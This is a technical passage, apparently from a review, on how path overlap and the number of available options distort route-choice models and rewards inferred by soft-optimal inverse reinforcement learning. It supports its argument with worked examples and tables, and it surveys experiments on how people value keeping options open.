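A route's path size is the sum of its stretches' shares of the route's length, each divided by the number of listed routes that use that stretch. The corridor has a path size of 1. The two routes beside the fountain share half their length, so each has a path size of 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.75. With b = 1, the corridor gets 1/2.5, or 40%, and the other two get 30% each.

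This correction needs a list of complete routes, which recursive models were meant to avoid. The 2022 comparison used the five shortest paths for each trip. A bad list distorts the answer. Suppose the modeller adds an hour-long detour that starts with the same minute towards the square. Three listed routes now share that minute, so the path sizes of the two sensible routes fall to 0.67 and the corridor's share rises to 43%, although almost nobody would take the detour. Later versions of the correction give less weight to long routes. The adaptive version weights routes by their predicted probabilities, so the modeller has to solve for all the probabilities together.

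Path size also depends on whole routes, so it doesn't fit into a step-by-step Bellman equation. *A Microscopic Decision Model for Route Choice and Event-Driven Revisions* (2018) explains that the recursive logit instead uses a link-size term, which approximates the overlap from the expected traffic on each link. This term can make the model slow to fit. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* reports that fitting the model to GPS traces from the Swedish town of Borlänge took 49 seconds without the term and about an hour with it.

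### Nests

A nested logit groups similar options and gives each group its own inverse temperature. Put the two fountain routes in a nest with inverse temperature βₖ, and let μ be the inverse temperature for the choice between the nest and the corridor. The nest has a value of −2 + (log 2)/βₖ, so the odds of the square against the corridor are

2^(μ/βₖ) to 1

If μ = βₖ, the odds are two to one and each route gets a third, as in the soft model. If βₖ is much larger than μ, the odds approach one to one. When μ/βₖ is 0.5, the corridor gets 41%. Raising βₖ from 1 to 4 also shrinks the premium for having two routes across from 0.69 to 0.17. For Pitis's eleven replies, a μ/βₖ ratio of 0.1 cuts the paraphrases' total share from 91% to 56%.

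Each route in the nest has its own shock plus one shared by the whole nest, and the ratio μ/βₖ sets the correlation between two routes, which is 1 − (μ/βₖ)². For routes that share half their length, a correlation of 0.5 means a ratio of 0.71, which gives the corridor 38%. At 95% overlap, the corridor gets 46%. Both percentages match those for shocks spread over the ground.

The modeller has to know the groups in advance. *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models* (2020) also explains that βₖ can't be smaller than μ in a model of rational choice, because the shock common to the nest would then have a negative variance. Street networks rarely divide into separate groups, because a route may share its first street with one alternative and its last with another. The link-nested logit handles this by treating every link as a nest and letting a route belong to many of them. *Generalized Multivariate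 Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice Sets* (2018) notes that estimating a separate scale for every link is generally difficult in a large network.

The nested recursive logit keeps the Bellman equation but lets β vary from state to state. If the walker has inverse temperature β at the door and βₖ at the fountain, the odds of choosing the square are 2^(β/βₖ) to 1, as in the ordinary nested logit. The correction disappears on the way home because the model only adjusts the value of later choices. All three routes leave the shop separately and have no further forks, so each gets probability 1/3 whatever the temperatures are, even though two of them merge.

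*Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) extends a newer fitting method to the nested model, subject to a condition on how the temperatures change along a route. It reports that the nested model often fits data better than the standard one. However, the nested model can take much longer to estimate, because its soft equations are no longer linear in exp(βV). In a study of bicycle routes on a network of 42,384 links, cited in the tutorial on recursive models, the standard model took an hour to estimate and the nested one took 336 hours.

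### A penalty at each fork

The choice-averse model also changes the split, by applying a penalty of κ log n to a menu of n options. The square has two options, so the odds of going there rather than to the corridor are 2^(1−κ) to 1. The corridor's share is 33% at κ = 0, 41% at κ = 0.5 and 50% at κ = 1. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* proposes this penalty as a solution to the overlap problem. The model needs no list of routes or groups, and fitting it to the Borlänge traces took 86 seconds.

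But the penalty depends on the number of exits at a fork, not on how similar the routes are, so it treats a choice between two sides of a fountain like a choice between two distant neighbourhoods. It also has no effect on the way home, where the shared minute comes after the only choice. With κ above 1, closing a route can make an unrelated route less popular. At κ = 2 the corridor gets 67%, but if one side of the fountain closes, the corridor's share drops to 50% because the square no longer requires a choice. Someone who dislikes choosing might behave this way, but similarity between the routes doesn't imply it.

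A larger network in the same paper shows that corrections can differ even in which routes they make equally likely. One of four equally costly routes goes straight to the destination. The other three start along the same street, which forks into an upper and a lower branch. The upper branch forks again, with one way leading directly to the destination and the other joining the lower branch for the last stretch. The fork penalty gives equal probabilities to both routes along the upper branch, because they pass the same forks. The adaptive path size model gives equal probabilities to the direct upper route and the lower route, because they overlap equally with other routes.

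### Similarity between whole movements

Bobu and colleagues wanted a correction for continuous movements, where no two options are exact copies but many are close. They divide each trajectory's Boltzmann weight by its total similarity to all the trajectories, including itself:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × reward) / Σ similarity

Similarity is highest for trajectories with identical features and falls along a bell curve as their features diverge. If similarity runs from 0 to 1, and the two fountain routes have similarity k to each other and none to the corridor, then the corridor has a total similarity of 1 and each fountain route has 1 + k. The corridor's probability is therefore (1 + k)/(3 + k). If the fountain routes are one bandwidth apart, where the bandwidth is the width of the bell curve, k is 0.61 and the corridor gets 45%. If they are two bandwidths apart, the corridor gets 36%.

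An online study tested whether people treat similar paths as separate options. One group saw a grid with an obstacle and two equally short paths around it, and 47.5% of them chose the left path. Another group saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% would go left, and the similarity model predicted 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, as if the three paths on the right counted as about 1.3 options. This differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the similarity model's. The result is good evidence against counting similar paths as fully separate, but with only 37 people in that comparison, it can't establish that people treat them as one.

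The method requires a modeller to know which features make movements seem similar to people, including features that don't affect the reward, such as which side of an obstacle a path passes. The right bandwidth is also uncertain. Bobu and colleagues choose the value that best fits the density of the sampled trajectories, but that value may not match the differences people notice. In their simulations, each model inferred rewards best when it had also generated the demonstrations, so correcting for similarity makes the inference less accurate if people treat every trajectory as separate.

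The correction didn't always make the robot's inferences more consistent. When the researchers pooled all twelve people's demonstrations for a task, the similarity model's inferences varied more between samples than the Boltzmann model's. They attribute this to the Boltzmann model's inferences depending mostly on demonstrations with few similar alternatives. Those inferences are consistent as long as these few demonstrations agree, but they can still be wrong.

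### Comparing the corrections

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, the 2026 review, also describes perturbed utility route choice, which assigns an amount of traffic to every link and penalizes concentrating it. Suppose the penalty on each link is its length times the square of its traffic. If a share x of walkers takes the corridor and the rest divide evenly at the fountain, the total penalty is 2x² + 1.5(1 − x)², which is smallest at x = 3/7, or about 43%. The model doesn't need a list of routes. However, different combinations of routes can often produce the same link traffic, so the traffic may not determine which route any individual takes.

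The table gives the corridor's share under each method that has a simple formula for this network. In the third column, the fountain routes separate only six seconds before the shop.

| Method | Half shared | 95% shared | Half shared, going home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft model | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Hard-value model | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Normal shocks spread over the ground | 38% | 46% | 38% |
| Path size, b = 1 | 40% | 49% | 40% |
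| Nested logit, ratio 0.5 | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Nested recursive logit, ratio 0.5 | 41% | 41% | 33% |
| Fork penalty, κ = 1 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Link traffic, squared penalty | 43% | 49% | 43% |

Without any adjustment, path size and link traffic come close to the figures for shocks spread over the ground. The nested logit can match those figures if the modeller resets the ratio for each amount of overlap. On the way out, the hard-value model and the fork penalty at κ = 1 agree with the transport researchers' preferred split, but only because the fork comes after the shared stretch. These two would suit a walker whose noise comes from deciding at forks. If the walker's tastes concern the places along the way, the methods that measure shared ground are a better fit.

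These corrections all address overlap between routes. The 2026 review warns that correlation has other sources, which need different treatment. A traveller's lasting tastes link one day's trip to the next, and congestion links different people's choices. The review recommends that researchers state which source their model represents and how they would distinguish it from a model with independent options. Pitis suggests one such check, whether the odds between two options change when a third appears. If the right side of the fountain were opened after being closed, the soft model would predict that the odds between the corridor and the left side stay at one to one. If walkers regard the two sides as the same route, the odds should move to two to one in favour of the corridor.

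## How the premium distorts inferred rewards

If an observer's model gives the square a premium that the walker doesn't feel, the inferred reward has to offset it, because no other quantity is free to change.

The error can go in either direction. An observer who applies the soft model to a walker who ignores the number of paths will infer that the walker dislikes open regions. An observer who applies the hard-value model to a soft-optimal walker will infer that the walker likes open regions.

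### The size and direction of the error

Suppose the square now has N equally good paths across it and the corridor still has one. Crossing the square gives the walker Δ more reward than taking the corridor. The walker's choice aversion is κd, and the observer's model assumes κm. A value of 0 gives the standard soft model, and a value of 1 cancels the premium for equally good paths. Without discounting, the walker's choices at the door satisfy

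log(odds of entering the square) = βΔ + (1 − κd) log N

The observer sees these odds and looks for the reward difference Δ̂ that explains them:

log(odds of entering the square) = βΔ̂ + (1 − κm) log N

Setting the right-hand sides equal gives

Δ̂ = Δ + (κm − κd)(log N)/β

This formula is derived here from the models' definitions and doesn't come from a published study. It assumes that the observer knows β and has plenty of data. It also applies to hard-value and noise-aware walkers, with κd = 1, because they value a set of equally good paths the same as one such path.

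With N = 10, β = 1 and Δ = 0, the walker has no reason to prefer either route. A walker who ignores path counts enters the square half the time. The soft model predicts ten-to-one odds in favour of the square, so an observer using it concludes that the walker dislikes the square by log 10, or 2.30. A soft-optimal walker with the same rewards enters the square 91% of the time. The hard-value model includes no premium, so an observer using it concludes that the walker likes the square by 2.30. The error is zero for either walker if the observer's model matches that walker.

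The table gives the error for other combinations.

| Walker | Enters the square | Error with κm = 0 (soft) | Error with κm = 0.5 | Error with κm = 1 (or hard-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κd = 0 | 91% | 0 | +1.15 | +2.30 |
| κd = 0.5 | 76% | −1.15 | 0 | +1.15 |
| κd = 1 | 50% | −2.30 | −1.15 | 0 |
| κd = 2 | 9% | −4.61 | −3.45 | −2.30 |

An observer who can't tell whether the walker's κ is 0 or 1 can halve the worst possible error by assuming 0.5 instead of either value. If the walker dislikes choosing, even the hard-value model infers too low a reward for the square.

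The error can reverse the sign of a preference. Suppose a walker who ignores path counts prefers the square by 1. They enter it 73% of the time, but the soft model predicts 91% for an indifferent walker, so an observer using that model infers a dislike of 1.30. With ten paths, this reversal happens for any real liking below 2.30. The hard-value model produces the opposite error. A soft-optimal walker who dislikes the square by 1 still enters it 79% of the time, and an observer using the hard-value model infers a liking of 1.30.

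### More data and a different β don't help

Collecting more walks makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer. After a hundred walks, fifty each way, the soft model's estimate is −2.30 with a standard error of about 0.20. After ten thousand walks with the same split, the estimate is the same but the standard error is 0.02. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that, in general, when the demonstrator doesn't follow the assumed model, the reward the model implies is still well defined but may not be the demonstrator's own.

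Changing β doesn't remove the error either. If the walker's inverse temperature is βd and the observer assumes βm, the inferred difference becomes

Δ̂ = (βd/βm)Δ + (κm − κd)(log N)/βm

Raising βm from 1 to 10 cuts the error from 2.30 to 0.23, but it also divides every genuine reward difference by ten, so the error is just as large relative to those differences. If κm = κd, the error disappears and only the rescaling remains.

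### Unequal paths and long horizons

For walkers in the choice-averse family, the formula still holds when the paths differ in value, because the penalty κ log N depends only on the number of paths. For other walkers, the error depends on how the path values are spread. If a hard-value walker takes the best path with probability π once in the square, the soft value exceeds that path's value by −(log π)/β, and the soft model understates the square's reward by this amount. For a noise-aware walker, the soft model understates the reward by the whole option premium.

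Suppose β = 1 and the square has one good path and three that are worse by 3. The error is then −0.14 for the hard-value walker and −0.53 for the noise-aware walker. For a hard-value walker, the error is therefore small in a region with one good path and many poor ones, unless the poor paths are very numerous. The soft model still gets the differences between the paths right, since a walker already in the square faces a one-off choice, so only the value of the square as a whole is wrong.

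Over a long horizon, the error accumulates along with the premium. Suppose a walker is indifferent between two endless regions, one with four equally good actions per state and one with two. At β = 1 and γ = 0.99, an observer using the soft model can explain this indifference with either a penalty of about 69 for entering the four-action region or a reward that is 0.69 lower on every step there.

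### Planning with the wrong reward

If the observer who inferred −2.30 from an even split uses the soft model to predict the same walker in the same building, the penalty of 2.30 cancels the premium of 2.30, and the model predicts an even split. The distortion therefore doesn't affect someone who only wants to imitate the walker in that building.

A planner that maximizes reward has no premium to cancel the penalty, so it always takes the corridor. If each minute of walking reduces reward by 1, it would walk up to 2.30 extra minutes to avoid the square, although the walker doesn't mind the square. For the walker who prefers the square by 1, the planner still picks the corridor and gets 1 less reward on every trip.

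The hard-value observer of a soft-optimal walker has the opposite problem. The observer's planner always crosses the square, and would still do so if the city closed nine of the ten paths. Even if the premium reflects real tastes that vary from day to day, the walker gained it by choosing among the paths each day, so a robot that fixes the path in advance gives the walker none of that benefit.

New layouts also expose the error when the observer keeps using the same model for prediction. Suppose the walker moves to a town whose square has a different number of paths, N′, and the observer carries over the inferred reward for being in a square. The predicted odds are then wrong by a factor of

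(N′/N)^(κd − κm)

The table gives the share of walks that cross the new square, after an observer has fitted each model to a square with ten paths.

| Paths across the new square | Walker who ignores counts | Soft model's prediction | Soft-optimal walker | Hard-value model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 50% | 17% | 67% | 91% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 91% | 91% |
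| 100 | 50% | 91% | 99% | 91% |

With two paths, the soft model predicts that the walker who ignores the number of paths will enter 17% of the time, but they still enter half the time. The prediction is too low because the model keeps the penalty that balanced a premium of log 10, and the premium is now only log 2. With a hundred paths, the premium is larger than the penalty, so the model predicts that the walker will enter more often than they do.

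Engineers usually infer a reward so that a system can act in new environments. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) point out in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that an engineer who knew where the system would operate could copy the human's policy instead. They add that some environments greatly amplify small disagreements between the true and inferred rewards, so no one can give a general bound on later performance without knowing something about the new environment.

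*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert itself if a reward close to the true one explains the expert's behavior under the soft model. This condition can hold even when the temperature is moderately wrong, because that error is equivalent to rescaling the reward. It probably doesn't hold across different layouts for the walker who ignores path counts. To explain an even split, the soft model needs a reward difference of −2.30 with ten paths and −0.69 with two, so no single reward for squares explains both.

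### Why shared features carry the error elsewhere

Observers usually estimate one weight for each feature, such as minutes in the open air, and apply it everywhere instead of estimating a reward for each place separately. This lets them estimate rewards for places where they have never seen the walker, but it also spreads the error to those places.

Suppose crossing the square involves one minute in the open air, and the observer starts with a weight of zero on time in the open. At β = 1, the soft model predicts an average of 0.91 minutes in the open per walk, but in the record, the walker who ignores path counts averages 0.5. The fitting procedure lowers the weight to −2.30, where the two averages agree. It can't attribute the gap to the model's premium because it doesn't adjust the premium.

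The observer now applies the weight to every minute outdoors. Suppose another route includes three minutes across a field with a single path, and takes as long as an indoor alternative. The observer predicts a penalty of 6.91 for the field, and so expects the walker to cross it once in a thousand trips, but the real walker crosses it half the time. The field has no option premium in any model, so the whole error comes from the weight the observer inferred from the square.

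If the record includes several squares, the shared weight is a compromise between them. Suppose the walker faces two choices equally often, one between a corridor and a ten-path square and the other between a corridor and a two-path square, and splits evenly in both. The best single weight is −log √20, or about −1.50. The soft model then predicts that the walker enters the ten-path square 69% of the time and the two-path square 31% of the time. Both predictions miss the actual 50%, and the weight is still well below its true value of zero.

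The error can also appear in the reward inferred for a feature unrelated to openness. If the squares in the record are sunny and the corridors are shaded, an observer whose list of features includes sunshine but not open space will conclude that the walker avoids the sun. If no feature on the list differs between the square and the corridor, the observer can't offset the premium by adjusting the inferred rewards, and the soft model still predicts 91%.

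### A separate reward for every action

An observer with enough data could drop the features and estimate a separate reward for each action in each state. The soft model then fits both squares exactly, with rewards of −2.30 for entering the ten-path square and −0.69 for entering the two-path square. One square no longer distorts the estimate for another, but both rewards are still wrong, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the rewards are right.

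Separate rewards also give no prediction for a new square, because its actions have no estimated rewards. To make a prediction, an observer has to decide which old rewards apply, and demonstrations don't fully determine that choice. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) study which changes to a reward function leave behavior in a given environment unchanged. One of them is potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.

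If the square has Φ = 2.30 and every other state has Φ = 0, with γ = 1, the reward for entering the square rises from −2.30 to 0, and the reward for each path across it falls by 2.30. Every complete route keeps its old total, so the observer can't tell from the demonstrations whether the penalty belongs to the entrance or to the paths. If the city later opens a gate into the square from a side street, people who use the gate avoid the penalty if the observer assigned it to the entrance from the door, but not if the observer assigned it to the paths. Shaping can move the spurious penalty but can't remove it, because it can't change the difference between the totals of two routes from the door to the shop.

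Some methods also let the amount of noise vary between states, which gives the premium another way to enter the reward. In *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022) multiply the entropy in each state by a weight μ(s), which replaces 1/β, and learn the weights along with the rewards. Their example is taxi drivers who choose more carefully in some parts of a city than in others. The difference between an entropy bonus and a penalty for departing from a uniform choice then changes from (log n)/β to μ(s) log n.

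If μ varies, noisier states get a larger premium even when all states have the same number of actions. Suppose a driver faces four equally good roads at every junction, with μ = 2 in one district and μ = 1 in another. The premium at each junction is log 4, or about 1.39, higher in the first district. If the driver is just careless there and gains nothing from the randomness, the observer will infer a reward that is 1.39 too low at each of those junctions. The method may still imitate the driver very well, since it has a parameter for how random the driver is in each place.

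### What the theorems allow

Skalse and Abate apply two standards, the stricter of which requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true one. They prove that two rewards give the same ranking only if they differ by potential shaping, by positive rescaling, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average. A spurious 2.30 on one of two routes is none of these, so it fails this standard. The hard-value observer also fails the weaker standard, agreement on the optimal policies, when a soft-optimal walker favours the worse region. With ten paths and β = 1, that happens if the corridor is better by less than 2.30. Of the theorems on misspecification discussed here, these bear most directly on option counts, because they compare the models that disagree about the premium.

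In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how far apart two rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1, to separate slight errors from serious ones. They first remove the differences that potential shaping and redistributing reward between outcomes can produce, then scale both rewards to the same length and take half the distance between them. The result is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

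In a world where the only decision that matters is whether to enter the square, this distance depends on the sign of Δ. Suppose the soft model underestimates Δ by 2.30. If the true difference is 1, the model gives −1.30 and the distance is 1, the maximum. If the true difference is 5, the model gives 2.70 and the distance is 0, because the observer still prefers the right route. In a world with more decisions, an error that leaves the sign unchanged can still matter, because it changes how the square compares with everything else.

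Hong and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion by a different method. They measure misspecification by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the assumed one, and reward error by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. They prove a negative result for any problem with continuous actions: for any dataset and assumed model, they can construct a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The construction raises the probability of exactly the actions that appear in the data, and they argue that such a demonstrator is unlikely to exist.

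Their positive theorem assumes that both policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, which means that the log-probability of each action curves downward by at least some constant c. The expected squared error is then at most 2/c times the average divergence. At the door, the walker who ignores path counts and the soft model give the same option probabilities of 50% and 91%, so the divergence is 0.55. For reward differences between −2.30 and 0, c is about 0.083, and the theorem limits the error to 3.66. The actual error is 2.30. With a thousand paths, the actual error is 6.91 but the limit is about 74, because c becomes tiny when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one option.

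Skalse and Abate (2024) object that squared distance between parameters is a poor measure, since two rewards can be close and still rank policies in opposite orders. They also criticize Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single reward fits the data best and for not establishing when strong log-concavity holds. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

For option counts, both papers are partly right. The error is proportional to κm − κd, so halving the mismatch halves the error, as Hong and colleagues would hope. But when two regions are nearly equally good, even a small error can reverse their ranking.

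### Experiments with the wrong set of options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) provides the most direct experimental evidence. It studies observers with wrong beliefs about what a person could have done. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging.

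The researchers simulated the problem in four 20×20 grids, each with a goal in one corner and patches of lava. The simulated person picked the best demonstration from one set of routes. The robot then inferred the reward with a Boltzmann model that summed over a different set. For each kind of mismatch, the researchers tested six random pairs of sets in each grid, 24 pairs in all. They measured regret, the true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right set.

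| Relation between the sets | Which sets contain the best route | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's set is part of the person's | Both | 0.04 |
| Robot's set includes the person's and more | Both | −0.04 |
| Sets partly overlap | Both | −0.001 |
| Robot's set includes the person's and more | Robot's only | 0.228 |
| Sets partly overlap | Robot's only | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch, so the robot usually behaved no worse. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. In these cases, the person's choice could be the worst route in the robot's set. The robot then inferred the opposite of the person's real preferences, for example that they liked walking long distances through lava.

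The first two means are exact opposites because swapping the person's set with the robot's turns one kind of mismatch into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse and the person would choose the same route from either set. Real errors may not balance out. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The regret was 0.666, and the robot was less certain about the reward than it would have been with the person's set.

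This study is directly relevant to the premium because the soft model sums over the set of routes. Suppose a soft-optimal walker knows only Nd of the paths across the square, while the observer counts Nm. The error is then log(Nd/Nm)/β. A walker who knows one path out of ten produces the same error of −2.30 as a walker who knows all ten and ignores their number. The experiments don't isolate this effect, since the researchers drew the sets at random and didn't vary how many routes passed through one region.

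Freedman and colleagues tentatively recommend giving the robot a large set of options, because this makes the most harmful mismatch less likely. That advice can backfire for open regions, because each path across the square that the observer includes but the walker doesn't consider further lowers the square's inferred reward. A large set is safer when the extra routes are spread fairly evenly over the alternatives than when most cross one open region.

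### Experiments with other biases

Chan and colleagues tested observers who assume Boltzmann rationality when the demonstrator has some other bias, such as short-sightedness or optimism. They generated 20 random problems, each with ten states, two actions per state and 64 possible reward functions. They computed the probability an exact Bayesian observer gave the true reward after watching up to 30 actions. Observers who knew the demonstrator's bias did well, and for most biases they could learn more than they would from a perfectly rational demonstrator. Observers who wrongly assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 10 could do worse than if they had ignored the demonstrations.

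In one of their grid examples, a short-sighted demonstrator walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A Boltzmann demonstrator would do this only if the nearby reward were worth nearly as much, so an observer who assumes the Boltzmann model underestimates how much the demonstrator values the distant reward. The soft observer who sees an even split at the door makes the same kind of mistake, attributing to the reward an effect of how the demonstrator plans.

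The comparison with option counts is only an analogy, because every state in the random problems has two actions and the Boltzmann model in this study is the noise-aware one, which has no option premium. But one finding suggests a practical approach, since observers who knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than those who assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator. Similarly, an observer who includes κ in the model and guesses 0.5 when the true value is 1 has half the error of the standard soft model.

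Hong and colleagues used the soft Bellman equation for both the observer and the simulated demonstrator in their tests. The only difference was that the demonstrator either underestimated how often moves go wrong or discounted the future too heavily. In three small grids, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the mismatch between the policies, and small mismatches caused only small errors. Because the observer and demonstrator used the same log-sum-exp, these results can't show what happens when only one of them values having options.

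They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer the pad's position, and its error fell as the researchers blended the assumed policy with one trained to copy the players. This is useful evidence that better models of people produce more accurate inferred rewards, but the only unknown was a position on a line. The experiment doesn't test whether an observer would mistake a region with many continuations for one that people like.

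*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies demonstrators who are still learning. It proves that an observer who knows only that the learner's average regret shrinks to zero can identify the best action but can't reliably recover the sizes of the rewards. If the learner approaches a hard-value Boltzmann policy, the observer can recover the Q-values, up to a constant in each state, from how often the learner takes each action.

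The premium doesn't affect that second result, because the same choices imply the same Q-values under both the soft and hard-value models. The models differ only in how they divide each Q-value between immediate reward and the value of the next state. An observer who infers only Q-values avoids the error, but can't predict what the demonstrator will do when the layout changes.

Learning can also produce the error gradually. Suppose a soft-optimal walker is indifferent between the square and the corridor, but starts by knowing only one of the ten paths across the square. They enter the square 50% of the time at first, 83% once they know five paths, and 91% once they know all ten. An observer who assumes from the start that the walker knows every path infers reward differences of −2.30, −0.69, and 0 in turn. The walker seems to lose a strong dislike of the square because the observer mistakes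 learning more paths for a change in reward.

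## What people do when a choice opens or closes options

An observer who assumes the wrong κ infers the wrong reward, so it matters how people value their options. Studies of drivers, shoppers and game players suggest values of κ from below 0 to almost 3. A value below 0 means that people like having options more than the soft model assumes, and a value near 3 means that they strongly dislike large menus.

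Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. The soft value describes how someone chooses between menus before picking anything from them. Route data and a few experiments record such choices, but most experiments on the number of options give each person a single menu and record whether they take anything and how satisfied they are.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

For their 2008 study, Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks. They split the driving into about 13,000 trips, discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, and fitted their models to a fifth of the rest. The table shows how well each model predicted the other 7,403 trips from their starting points and destinations.

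| Prediction | Share of distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of their distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Hard-value model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Cheapest route under the hard-value model's rewards | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Soft model, most likely route | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The soft model did best on both measures, and the differences were statistically significant. But neither measure shows much about whether the drivers valued having many routes. The soft model's most likely route is the one with the highest total reward, regardless of how many alternatives there are. Counting paths affects the prediction only through the rewards the model learned. Choosing the route with the highest total reward under the hard-value model's rewards closes about 30% of the gap in matched distance.

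The probability that a model gives to the drivers' actual routes depends on path counts. The soft model scored higher on this measure, but that is only a weak test of path counting because the model's sum over routes left out poor ones.

The fitted soft model also includes a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment. Areas with many short segments tend to offer many routes, so an observer who credits drivers with too large a premium would need a penalty like this to offset it. A simpler explanation is that drivers lose time at junctions, but the fitted model can't distinguish between the two explanations.

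### An estimate of κ from GPS traces

*A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* estimates κ directly from 1,832 car trips in Borlänge, which include over 37,000 choices of road link. The link-size term in the table corrects for overlapping routes, and a lower fit score is better.

| Model | κ (standard error) | Fixed cost per link | Fit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard soft model | 0 by assumption | 1.155 | 5.648 |
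| With κ | 0.199 (0.042) | 0.936 | 5.627 |
| With link size | 0 by assumption | 1.251 | 4.874 |
| With κ and link size | 0.624 (0.035) | 0.567 | 4.978 |
| With κ, link size and their interaction | 0.481 (0.048) | 0.744 | 4.957 |

The estimates of κ all lie between 0 and 1, which means that these drivers like having options, but less than the soft model assumes. This is a milder claim than the paper's conclusion that drivers "suffer from choice aversion". A driver with κ = 0.199 keeps 80% of the soft model's premium for equally good roads, and welcomes a second exit at a junction if they would take it more than 13% of the time. Even at κ = 0.624, a driver keeps 38% of the premium.

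One reason to doubt even the milder claim is that κ mostly replaces a penalty that was already in the model. Each link in Borlänge leads to about 2.9 others on average, so κ = 0.199 adds a penalty of about 0.21 per link. The fixed penalty per link falls by 0.22 when κ is added, so the total barely changes. The same happens in the models with link size, where κ adds about 0.66 and the fixed penalty falls by 0.68. The estimate of κ therefore depends on the small difference in penalty between large and small junctions. At κ = 0.199, the penalty is only 0.14 higher at a junction with four exits than at one with two.

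Large junctions also differ from small ones in other ways. The Borlänge data don't record traffic signals, and the paper leaves out the turn angles that earlier studies of the same trips included. If large junctions have more signals or more awkward turns, drivers who only dislike delays will look as if they dislike having more options.

The model with both κ and link size reduces to the model with link size alone when κ is zero, so its best fit can't be worse. Yet its fit score is worse, at 4.978 against 4.874. Either the search stopped before it found the best values, or the link-size term differed between the two runs. Either way, the figure of 0.624 is less reliable than its small standard error suggests.

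Adding κ alone improves the score by only 0.021, compared with 0.774 for link size. Across 20 random draws of held-out trips, the standard model and the models with one correction each performed about equally well. The method also needs a lot of data. Fitting it to 100 trips simulated without choice aversion gave a κ of 0.54, with a standard error of 0.36.

A road closure would be a cleaner test. When κ is above 0, closing one exit of a junction can reduce traffic on routes that avoid the junction, which never happens in the soft model. Under the condition the paper derives, closing one of three exits has this effect at κ = 0.199 if fewer than about 8% of the drivers passing through the junction used that exit. The two models then predict opposite changes in traffic on the routes that avoid the junction, and an observer could check which occurs without estimating any rewards.

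### Paying to keep doors open

In an experiment, the researcher can set the rewards, so a fixed penalty at each junction can't be mistaken for a dislike of options. In *Keeping doors open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) ran four experiments with a computer game in which players earn money by clicking inside rooms. In one version, all the rooms stay available. In the other, each click elsewhere shrinks an unused door by a fifteenth of its original width, so a room disappears after 15 clicks without a visit.

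Players who faced the threat of losing rooms spent more effort and money on keeping them available, even rooms that seemed to interest them little. They went back to shrinking doors so often that their earnings fell by 15%, and they kept going back when each switch also carried a cash fee.

A soft-optimal player would also sometimes give up reward to keep a door open, but rarely for a room it would seldom enter. Suppose there are two rooms and the player would enter the poorer one on a share π of clicks if neither could disappear. Visiting the poorer room then gives up log((1 − π)/π)/β in reward and preserves an option worth −log(1 − π)/β on each of the next 15 clicks. At π = 1%, the player gives up 4.60/β to preserve a total of 0.15/β. The benefit exceeds the loss only if π is above roughly 12%, whatever the value of β. The option premium therefore can't explain why people give up reward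 to protect rooms that they would almost never use.

Shin's doctoral thesis, *Three essays in marketing*, which includes this work, reports that the last experiment gave initial evidence for a kind of loss aversion "rather than a desire for flexibility". Loss aversion is a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. It would make people defend an option they already have without making them seek out new ones, whereas the soft value treats gaining an option and losing it as equal and opposite. Someone who saw only the version with shrinking doors could easily mistake this dislike of losing options for a general liking for them.

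### The lure of choice

Bown, Read and Summers (*The lure of choice*, 2002) tested how people value a menu before choosing from it. In two of their three studies, participants chose between a single item and a pair of items, and those who took the pair then picked one item from it. Participants were more likely to end up with a given item if it was offered in the pair than if it was offered alone.

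Bown's (2006) doctoral thesis, also called *The lure of choice*, reports ten experiments with 2,426 participants. In the early ones, participants chose among two good items and an inferior one, the lure. The thesis and the paper report some of the same work, so they are not independent evidence.

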